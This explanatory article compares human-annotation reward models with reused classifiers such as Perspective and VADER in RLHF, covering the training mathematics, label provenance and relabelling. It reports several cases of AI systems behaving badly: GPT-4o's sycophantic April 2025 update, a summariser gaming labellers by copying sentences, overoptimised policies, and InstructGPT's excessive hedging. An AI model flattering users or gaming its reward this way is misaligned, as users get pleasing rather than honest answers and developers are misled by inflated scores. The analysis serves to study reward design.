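# Reward models trained on human annotations versus off-the-shelf classifiers in RLHF

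## What does the reward do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model towards responses that people want. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. A scoring program then gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In the best-known form of RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human judgments about which of several responses is better. Developers can instead take a classifier that someone else has already trained, for instance to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, and use its output as the reward. This costs very little and avoids the time and expense of collecting new judgments, but the policy then depends on whatever that classifier happened to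 learn.

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) extended it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed nearly the same recipe. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a commercial model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) still treats the InstructGPT recipe as canonical.

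### The pipeline in order

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of web text. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush's name and then runs on into state governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this problem objective mismatch, because pretraining captures the statistics of language while the user has a goal of their own. For many tasks, the model can't be trained directly on that goal because nobody can write it down as a formula. Their example is a user who wants a funny answer.

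Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate, token by token, good answers written by people. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote these answers, and the dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. Imitation gives the model examples of acceptable answers, but no information about which of two answers is better or which answers to avoid.

In RLHF, the policy gets information about which answers people prefer from the reward function. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank sets of responses to 33,000 prompts, then fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm used the scores to update the policy. Those 31,000 prompts had no human labels, so the contractors' opinions of the new answers could affect the policy only through the reward model's predictions.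 This worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so why not ask people for numbers? Ziegler and colleagues tried this early on and found that people had trouble giving consistent ones. People compare more reliably than they grade. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns their comparisons back into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

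P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the reward model, developers show it pairs in which a labeller has chosen one response and rejected the other, and minimise

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A few values show how this behaves.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
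|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

The training loss is high when a reward model ranks a pair of responses in the wrong order. Once the order is correct by a wide margin, further training on that pair barely changes the model.

RLHF assumes, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain, that people's feedback follows from some underlying reward function and that a neural network can approximate it. However, OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats the remaining disagreement as noise around one true score, which is convenient but doubtful when labellers simply want different things.

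The reward model is usually built from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took their supervised model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next token, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response. They used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because training reward models at the larger size could be unstable.

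### Training against the score

Left alone with a score to maximise, a policy will find odd text that scores well. The standard protection is the KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy departs from the model it started as. Ziegler and colleagues write the net reward for a response y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where π is the policy, ρ the starting model, and β a coefficient that the developers choose. Suppose a response scores 2.0, β is 0.1 and the log-probability ratio is 8, which means that the policy now produces this response about 3,000 times as readily as the starting model did. The penalty is 0.8 and the net reward 1.2. A duller response that scores 1.5, and that the policy produces no more often than before, keeps its whole 1.5 and comes out ahead. (Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,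 hence the name.)

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied. It also keeps the output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful, which limits overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the output gets further from what the developers wanted. In their experiments on writing style, labellers judged only the style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

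The coefficient β also determines how much a difference in score changes a response's probability. The policy that maximises the average net reward gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). At β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 1, the factor is 2.7. A coefficient that suits one reward function can therefore be far too weak or too strong for another whose scores spread over a different range.

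Two algorithms do most of the optimising. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. An extra network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and the gap between what arrives and what the value model predicted is the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Because it takes several steps on the same batch, it also needs a brake. For each token it maximises

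min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ratio is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The documentation of an open-source implementation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, gives 0.2 for ε. With that setting, a good token earns no further increase from a batch once it has become 20% more likely. The cost of PPO is memory, since the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model all have to be at hand.

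Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model, a network that is typically as large as the policy itself according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO measures each against the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The clipping is the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss rather than a deduction from the reward.

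GRPO's advantages stay the same if we add 100 to all four scores or divide them all by 1,000. A classifier that rates all four responses as almost certainly harmless, with outputs of 0.998, 0.997, 0.997 and 0.996, therefore yields the same advantages as scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Lambert describes the general bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses hardly differ. With a nearly saturated classifier, GRPO may be amplifying noise. Some versions leave out the division for this reason.

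### Any scorer will do

At their core, PPO and GRPO both take the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled text more likely and multiply it by the advantage. The reward affects this update only through the advantage. Neither algorithm differentiates through the reward function, so the reward can come from a neural network, a few lines of code or a person entering scores.

Lambert allows for other sources of reward when he describes RLHF as using a learned model of preferences "(or any other classification model)". In Hugging Face's software, the reward model is one argument, next to the policy, the starting model and the value model. The documentation includes a test command that uses an ordinary pretrained language model, with no training on preferences, as a dummy reward model, only to check that the trainer runs. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based verifier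 for the reward while training a policy to solve mathematical problems with tools. Its objective also leaves out the KL penalty, an omission Lambert reports is now common in training for reasoning.

Ziegler and colleagues made a clean comparison between a classifier and a reward model by using each as the reward for the same task, continuing a passage from a book with positive sentiment. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its log odds that the text was positive as the reward. They also used the classifier in place of a human annotator, having it pick the best of several continuations, and fitted a reward model to its picks. Learning the reward from comparisons lost little when there were enough of them. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, training against the reward model raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training against the classifier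 directly.

When real people supplied the labels, a policy whose reward model had learned from only 5,000 human comparisons beat the policy trained on the review classifier in 77% of human evaluations. Both runs successfully optimised their reward, but the review classifier's score was a poorer proxy for what the labellers meant by positive sentiment in a story. The result comes from one small task with a 2019 model, and the judges came from the same labelling company as the people who supplied the comparisons, which somewhat favours the reward model.

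### A reward model is not quite a classifier

Reward models and classifiers are hard to tell apart as software. Lambert notes that developers most often implement a reward model with something like AutoModelForSequenceClassification, a template from the Transformers library that also serves for classifiers. In both, a language model processes the text and a small final layer converts its internal state into an output. They differ in their training data and in how the final layer's output is used. A classifier is trained on single labeled texts, and the sigmoid (or its equivalent for several labels) converts its output for one text into a probability. A reward model is trained on pairs of texts instead, with the sigmoid applied to the difference between their outputs.

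A toxicity classifier's output of 2.0 before the sigmoid corresponds to an estimated 88% probability that the text is toxic, whereas a reward model's score of 2.0 has meaning only in comparison with another response's score. Reward model scores have no upper or lower bound, and adding a constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, so developers can choose which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses.

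The constant offset in a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face's sample log shows a score of 3.92 for a summary of one Reddit post and 6.84 for a summary of another. Nothing in the loss makes those two scores comparable, so they don't show that the second summary is better. The offset does little harm during training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and PPO's value model can learn to predict the offset. But it makes rejecting every response that scores below zero an arbitrary rule for a reward model, although the same rule is sensible for a classifier's log odds.

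### Doing without the reward slot

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, removes the separate reward. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which expresses the policy in terms of the scores, and solves it for the scores. Any policy therefore implies a score for each response, equal to β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, leaving a loss on the policy itself that falls as the policy shifts towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowered that of the rejected one by 4, the implied score gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. This gives a 73% probability that the chosen response is preferred and a loss of 0.31.

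Standard DPO doesn't generate or score new responses during training, so it has no step where a classifier could be used. A classifier can still help create the training data by determining which of two responses is labeled as chosen, but this records only the order of the scores, not the gap between them. A pair with harmlessness scores of 0.99 and 0.01 is therefore treated the same as a pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49.

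## Where do human judgments enter the pipeline?

Nearly every scorer relies on human judgments. These may be comparisons made last month between two answers from an earlier version of the policy, or a film rating of four stars out of ten given more than fifteen years ago. Human judgment can enter a training run at eight points, which the table lists roughly in the order a developer meets them.

| Entry point | What people supply | What it fixes |
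|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Written answers to prompts | The behaviour the policy imitates before any reward exists |
| Choice of prompts | Questions and tasks | The situations in which the policy earns reward at all |
| Labelling guidelines | Priorities and rules for hard cases | What "better" means to the labellers |
| Comparisons | Choices between responses | The order that the reward model learns |
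| User ratings | Thumbs up or down in the product | Which answers pleased the person who asked |
| Written principles or rubrics | Instructions for an AI judge | The judge's standard, but not its individual verdicts |
| Labels behind a reused classifier | Earlier judgments of other material | What the classifier's output means |
| Final evaluation | Ratings of the trained policy | Whether developers believe the training worked |

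Few runs use human judgments at all eight points. InstructGPT used them in demonstrations, prompts, guidelines, comparisons and a final evaluation. In a run that takes its reward from a toxicity classifier, people might only have chosen the prompts and, years earlier, labelled the classifier's data.

Labelling guidelines are easy to overlook, but they can change which response a labeller prefers. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something dangerous, the same labeller could therefore prefer a full answer when ranking for training and a refusal in the final evaluation.

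The chosen response in a comparison only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. Labellers often mark their preference on a five- or eight-step scale, but some projects, including Anthropic's early work, reduced this to a binary choice before training. A user's thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it can't be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss, which needs pairs, although methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can learn from single responses marked good or bad.

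Written principles replace individual verdicts with a general instruction. Interconnects' *Beyond human data*, an essay from Lambert's newsletter, describes how Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model checked its own answers against a list of rules and revised those that broke one. A model then picked the better of two answers, and a preference model learned to score text from these picks. People wrote the rules, but they did not decide how the rules applied to each answer. (Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, and AI ones for harmlessness.)

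Reused labels are appealing largely because new ones are expensive. In Lambert's example, a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard more of the data in the early batches than in the later ones. Many new teams therefore skip collecting human data and use AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models, which still depend on human judgments that someone else collected.

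### The people behind four reused scorers

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that rates the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will remain active only until December 31, 2026. Crowdworkers and other annotators read online comments and provided the labels. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowdworkers rated, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 million training records for that year's version of the service. Human annotators labelled these records for toxicity, using text that customers had sent to the service, some of it translated.

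*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Annotators were officially asked to apply this definition, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that the annotation scheme required a comment to meet only half of it. A rude remark could count as toxic even if it would drive nobody away, and so could a civil remark that would make someone want to leave. They also found no documentation of who the annotators were.

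People disagree a great deal about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, when the Perspective classifier gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only half the participants agreed. Participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, with other factors held constant.

Rating a comment for toxicity is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply. The original Civil Comments raters did not see the post that a comment answered, but a chatbot's reply can hardly be judged without the request. Instructions for stealing a car can be polite, so a toxicity score gives a chatbot little reason to avoid them. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input. A 300-word reply runs to about 1,800 characters, so more than two thirds of it would have no effect on the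 reward.

The labels behind the service also change over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without providing version numbers that users could pin. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of sentence openings from the web. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49% overall. A developer who repeated a training run a year later could have used a different reward under the same name.

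The human judgments behind the Dynabench hate-speech model are better documented. On the Dynabench platform, people write examples to fool a model, which researchers then retrain on those examples. *Dynabench* (2021) explains that the team hired and trained analysts for the hate-speech task instead of paying crowdworkers. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes 20 annotators who produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. The annotators wrote most entries themselves, edited some to reverse the correct label, and checked one another's work. They judged whether each text was abusive speech targeting a group characteristic such as religion or gender. Agreement was high in the second round (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderate in the third (0.55), when annotators took inspiration from real hateful content online.

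Those 20 people did not produce all of the classifier's labels. The version that developers usually download, the target model of the fourth round, was also trained on 11 older datasets with 468,928 entries. Its builders repeated the second round's roughly 8,000 training entries a hundred times, which produced about 800,000 examples, more than all the older datasets together. Much of the training data therefore consisted of short statements that annotators had written to expose an earlier classifier's mistakes. This is useful for detecting disguised hate, but hate is a narrow criterion for judging a chatbot's replies. The definition doesn't cover dangerous advice or an insult to one user that makes no reference to a group.

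In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such classifiers on text from language models. They labelled 7,838 texts about identity groups, written by six models, as hateful or not. Perspective and the Dynabench model had similar F1 scores, 0.821 and 0.825. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) But Perspective scored 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and only 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Swearing appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples and 53% of GPT-4's, and Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless samples correctly. Used as a reward, it would have penalised a good deal of enthusiastic praise. Around 70% of the samples came from jailbreak prompts, which circumvent a model's safeguards, and the models are now several generations old. The figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations with current assistants, but they do show that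 a classifier that is accurate on one model's text may be inaccurate on another's.

The human judgments behind IMDb sentiment models come from the reviewers themselves. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) collected 50,000 film reviews and labeled each one using the reviewer's own star rating. Reviews with seven or more stars out of ten were positive, those with four or fewer were negative, and the researchers left out the rest. The ratings recorded how good the reviewers thought the film was, and no independent reader had to judge the tone of the text. A classifier trained on these labels therefore estimates whether a text resembles a review by someone who liked a film. Rewarding that resemblance roughly fits the task of continuing film reviews, but it can be perverse for a chatbot, since a correct answer about a terminal illness should not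 sound like an enthusiastic film review.

VADER is further still from a judgment of whole responses, because it is a list of words with some rules for combining them. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, had ten online workers rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept about 7,500. The workers judged each item on its own. "Good" has an average rating of 1.9, for example. When "not" comes before it, the published code multiplies the rating by −0.74, which gives −1.41, and then squeezes the total x into the range from −1 to 1:

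score = x / √(x² + 15) = −1.41 / √(1.98 + 15) ≈ −0.34

The score for a chatbot's reply comes from thousands of human judgments about words and a formula that the researchers chose. No one rated the phrase "not good", and no one considered whether a sentence was true, useful or safe.

### What counts as RLHF?

All four scorers contain human judgments, but whether training a policy against one of them counts as reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on the definition, and researchers use incompatible definitions.

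On the strict view, RLHF requires people to judge the behaviour that the run is training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) includes crowdworkers' pairwise preferences in its description of RLHF for language models. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines RLHF through human preference judgments on a language model's outputs. The view is restrictive because feedback is normally a response to something, and a person who marked a Wikipedia comment as toxic in 2016 was not responding to a model built later.

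Yet Wu and colleagues also use the term RLHF loosely, applying it to an experiment in which the reward is 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score. They justify using Perspective as a reward model on the grounds that it was trained on millions of human annotations, but acknowledge that it was never trained on their starting model's outputs. There is a practical case for this usage, since many of the engineering problems are the same whichever scorer supplies the reward.

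A third usage reserves RLHF for human labels and calls the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge supplies them. This distinction reflects a real difference in who decides each case, but it doesn't clearly cover classifiers. Lambert's Interconnects essay proposes a wider category, reinforcement learning from computational feedback (RLCF), for any computed reward, and explicitly includes a Hugging Face detoxification example. Lambert's textbook is more permissive, since it allows "any other classification model" in RLHF, so Lambert's writings contain both usages.

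The loose view is hard to limit. If human labels anywhere in a scorer's training history are enough, an AI judge also qualifies, because it learned from human text and usually from human preferences as well, and RLAIF becomes a kind of RLHF. The strict view has a milder version of the same problem, since even InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses from related models rather than from the final training stage. Whether humans judged "the behaviour being trained" is therefore a matter of degree, though film reviews are much further from that behaviour than responses from an earlier version of the same assistant.

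Some conclusions hold whether or not training against an off-the-shelf classifier counts as RLHF. For example, if PPO becomes unstable when rewards vary too widely, that is true of PPO whatever the training is called. But a lower toxicity score is not evidence that RLHF produces answers people prefer unless people also compare the answers. The definition matters most for negative results. Suppose a policy trained against Perspective, a toxicity classifier, still gives dangerous advice in polite language. If this training counts as RLHF, then RLHF has failed to make a model safe. Under a stricter definition, the experiment didn't test RLHF, and it shows what happens when a reward omits the thing that matters. A reader can avoid the ambiguity by checking who judged which text and what question they were answering.

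### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

Human judgments can be wrong even when people rate the policy's own outputs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Part of the update's reward came from users who had rated ChatGPT's answers in their own conversations. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

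In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

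This could happen without any fault in the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a predictor of user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the predicted ratings are added with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. With the same scores and a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

The evidence for this explanation is OpenAI's own assessment. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the ratings may have contributed, but by an unknown amount. The mechanism is plausible, and the underlying worry was not new. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that human preference data can pass on to a model. He also mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Users who click a thumb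 are nearly always rating answers to their own prompts, and someone who has just stated an opinion is poorly placed to reward a model for disagreeing with it.

Human judgment entered again at the final evaluation. Users in small-scale tests seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it relied on the user tests and the favourable metrics, a decision it later called wrong. The user tests were a weak check for sycophancy because they measured much the same approval that had gone into the reward.

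## What does labelling the model's own outputs add?

A developer who collects new labels chooses both the question people answer and the text they judge. With an off-the-shelf classifier, someone else made both choices, often years earlier. A well-chosen question brings the reward closer to what the developer wants, and labelling the policy's own outputs makes the reward more accurate on the responses that training produces. These benefits are easy to confuse because a new round of labelling usually brings both.

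### The labelling loop

The RLHF pipeline becomes a loop if people go back to labelling after training. The trained policy writes several new responses to each prompt, people rank them or pick the best under written guidelines, and the developers refit the reward model and train again. Labelling is offline if there is a single round, all on text from the starting model, and online if people keep judging recent output while training continues. Ziegler and colleagues tried both with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, and the loss extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options, with the predicted chance of picking response b equal to e^(r_b) divided by the sum of e^(r) over all four. In the online runs, the policy wrote 2 million responses, and training paused whenever the labels fell behind a schedule. Three quarters of the labels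 beyond the initial batch were due by the halfway point. The researchers refitted the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the pretrained language model and using every label so far.

InstructGPT was closer to the offline version. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO. For each of the 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, and the dataset held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. These comparisons were far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt in one training step.

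### Choosing the question

Ziegler and colleagues had two human-labelled style tasks, in which the policy continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. People preferred the policies trained with only 5,000 picks per task to the original model for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. Policies trained with 20,000 picks did about as well.

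The labellers made all 5,000 sentiment choices on text from the starting model, so labelling the policy's later outputs can't explain why the policy trained on those choices beat the one trained on the Amazon review classifier. Most of the advantage probably came from the question the labellers were asked, though some may have come from labelling book text, since the classifier was trained on reviews.

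The guidelines also told labellers to consider the mood of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A review classifier had no reason to learn these rules. A bug later showed how well the reward model had learned the rule about explicit text. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained to get the lowest ratings while still writing fluent English. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

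Developers can also get too much of a behaviour they ask labellers to reward. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their labellers to reward epistemic humility, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball was that nobody could predict the outcome accurately.

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, while OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. To see whether the reward reflected only these contractors' preferences, the researchers hired other labellers who had produced no training data. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. In a separate test, reward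 models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of labellers left out of it 69.6% of the time. The learned preferences weren't peculiar to a few individuals, although the new labellers came from the same vendors as the original ones.

### Why labels go out of date

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 200 words and find anything beyond that tiresome. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, so the longer answer tends to win in the labelled pairs, and the reward model learns that longer is better. This is correct for all the text labelled so far. Training then pushes the answers to 400 and then 800 words, and the score keeps rising while people like the answers less and less. A second batch of labels would include pairs of 200-word and 600-word answers in which people chose the shorter one, and the refitted reward model could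 learn to give overlong answers lower scores.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the problem more generally. Let θ_start be the reward-model parameters that best predict people's choices on the starting policy's text, and θ_now those that best predict their choices on the current policy's text. By definition,

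loss of θ_start on current text ≥ loss of θ_now on current text

and the two losses are typically equal only before the policy has moved. More labels on the starting text bring the fitted model closer to θ_start, so even an unlimited supply wouldn't close the gap. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgment everywhere, which seems safe. Sampling from the current policy and asking people again is the direct remedy, because the new labels aim the fit at θ_now.

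Ziegler and colleagues tested this with real labellers in online and offline runs. Each row compares two policies with the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Share of comparisons the online policy won |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

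Online labelling made no difference to style but seemed to help with summaries. The offline policy often summarised Reddit posts inaccurately. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit instead of 64%.) I would not rely heavily on the summary results.

The Reddit policy with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 by 60% to 40%, so two training runs could differ by nearly as much as the online and offline policies did.

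Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with eight random seeds for most settings. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, refitted the small reward model and trained a policy. After one round, the large model's score for the policy fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting model. After four rounds, the score stayed above zero at the same distance.

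Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also used more labels. A variant that used only the newest round's labels, the same number as in round one, also avoided the collapse, so the benefit didn't come only from having more labels. Gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round also helped, because a policy that had already overoptimized was hard to correct with a better reward model. The experiments used small models and a simulated labeller without human fatigue or inconsistency, so human relabelling may well help less.

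### Can a KL penalty replace relabelling?

If the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model whose text people labelled, the reward model should stay accurate, and a second batch of labels should add little. The style tasks fit this argument. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and offline labels were enough.

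At 10 nats, though, the policy is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as the starting model to produce the policy's typical response, so "close" is generous. The reward model was already scoring text that it would rarely have seen among its labels, and it still worked, perhaps because cheerful prose is easy to recognise. The summarisation runs also had a KL penalty, and online labelling still did better there, though those results are noisy.

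Ackermann and colleagues tested the argument more directly on Reddit summaries, again with a larger reward model in place of people. They varied the strength of the penalty and found that the best setting improved ordinary PPO, but not to the level of their own method. That method collects no new labels. It refits the reward model on the old pairs and gives each pair the weight

w = [π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [ρ(chosen) · ρ(rejected)]

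where π is the current policy and ρ the starting model. If the policy has become six times as likely to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts three times. After three stages of training, the policy beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, against 59.6% for ordinary PPO.

Much of the gain came from changing the KL penalty. At each new stage, the researchers also measured the policy's departure from its latest version instead of from the original model. That change alone, with the first reward model left as it was, raised the win rate to 67.5%, which accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted only about 1.4% more. The contribution of the reweighting is therefore uncertain, particularly as each version in this comparison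 was trained only once.

A strong penalty also has a drawback, since Ouyang and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient significantly lowered the reward on validation prompts. Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.0001, and their first-round collapse came at a KL divergence of around 200 nats, which a run with a stronger penalty might never reach. The penalty can probably replace relabelling when a modest change in behaviour is enough, but a developer who wants a large change needs labels on the changed policy's outputs.

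### The summariser that learned to copy

Neither remedy helps when labellers reward the wrong thing. The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained with 60,000 online labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A rule that copies the first three sentences did even better, beating the summariser in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

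The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policy was accurate in 26 and 29 cases, and the original GPT-2 in 6 of each. A version that began with supervised training copied much less but was accurate in only 11 and 20. The labellers may have been right to prefer the copying policy to this version too.

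Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the model's output to the human references. The researchers suggest that labellers could work faster by relying on a quick check for copied sentences. This is the main evidence here about haste, but it is indirect because it rests on what labellers chose, not how long they took. More rounds of labels from the same people under the same instructions would have rewarded the same shortcut. Online collection made the problem harder to catch, because a careless worker's labels could reach the reward model before anyone had assessed them. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelling in batches, with the reward model frozen between them, was the better compromise.

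### Disagreement between labellers

The same project measured how often two people picked the same response out of four, where guessing would give 25%. Pairs of researchers agreed a little over 60% of the time, while pairs of hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. The paper is inconsistent about these last two figures, since the main text gives them for agreement between researchers and labellers. The task was partly a matter of taste, but taste alone would not explain this gap. The researchers presumably shared a clearer idea of the task or took more care.

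InstructGPT's additional labellers, who had taken no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the original contractors' 72.6%. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money. As a rough estimate, if every pair is equally hard and each label matches the majority view with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to the original contractors' 0.726 gives p ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six would differ from the majority view. A vote among three labellers would match it about 93% of the time, at three times the price.

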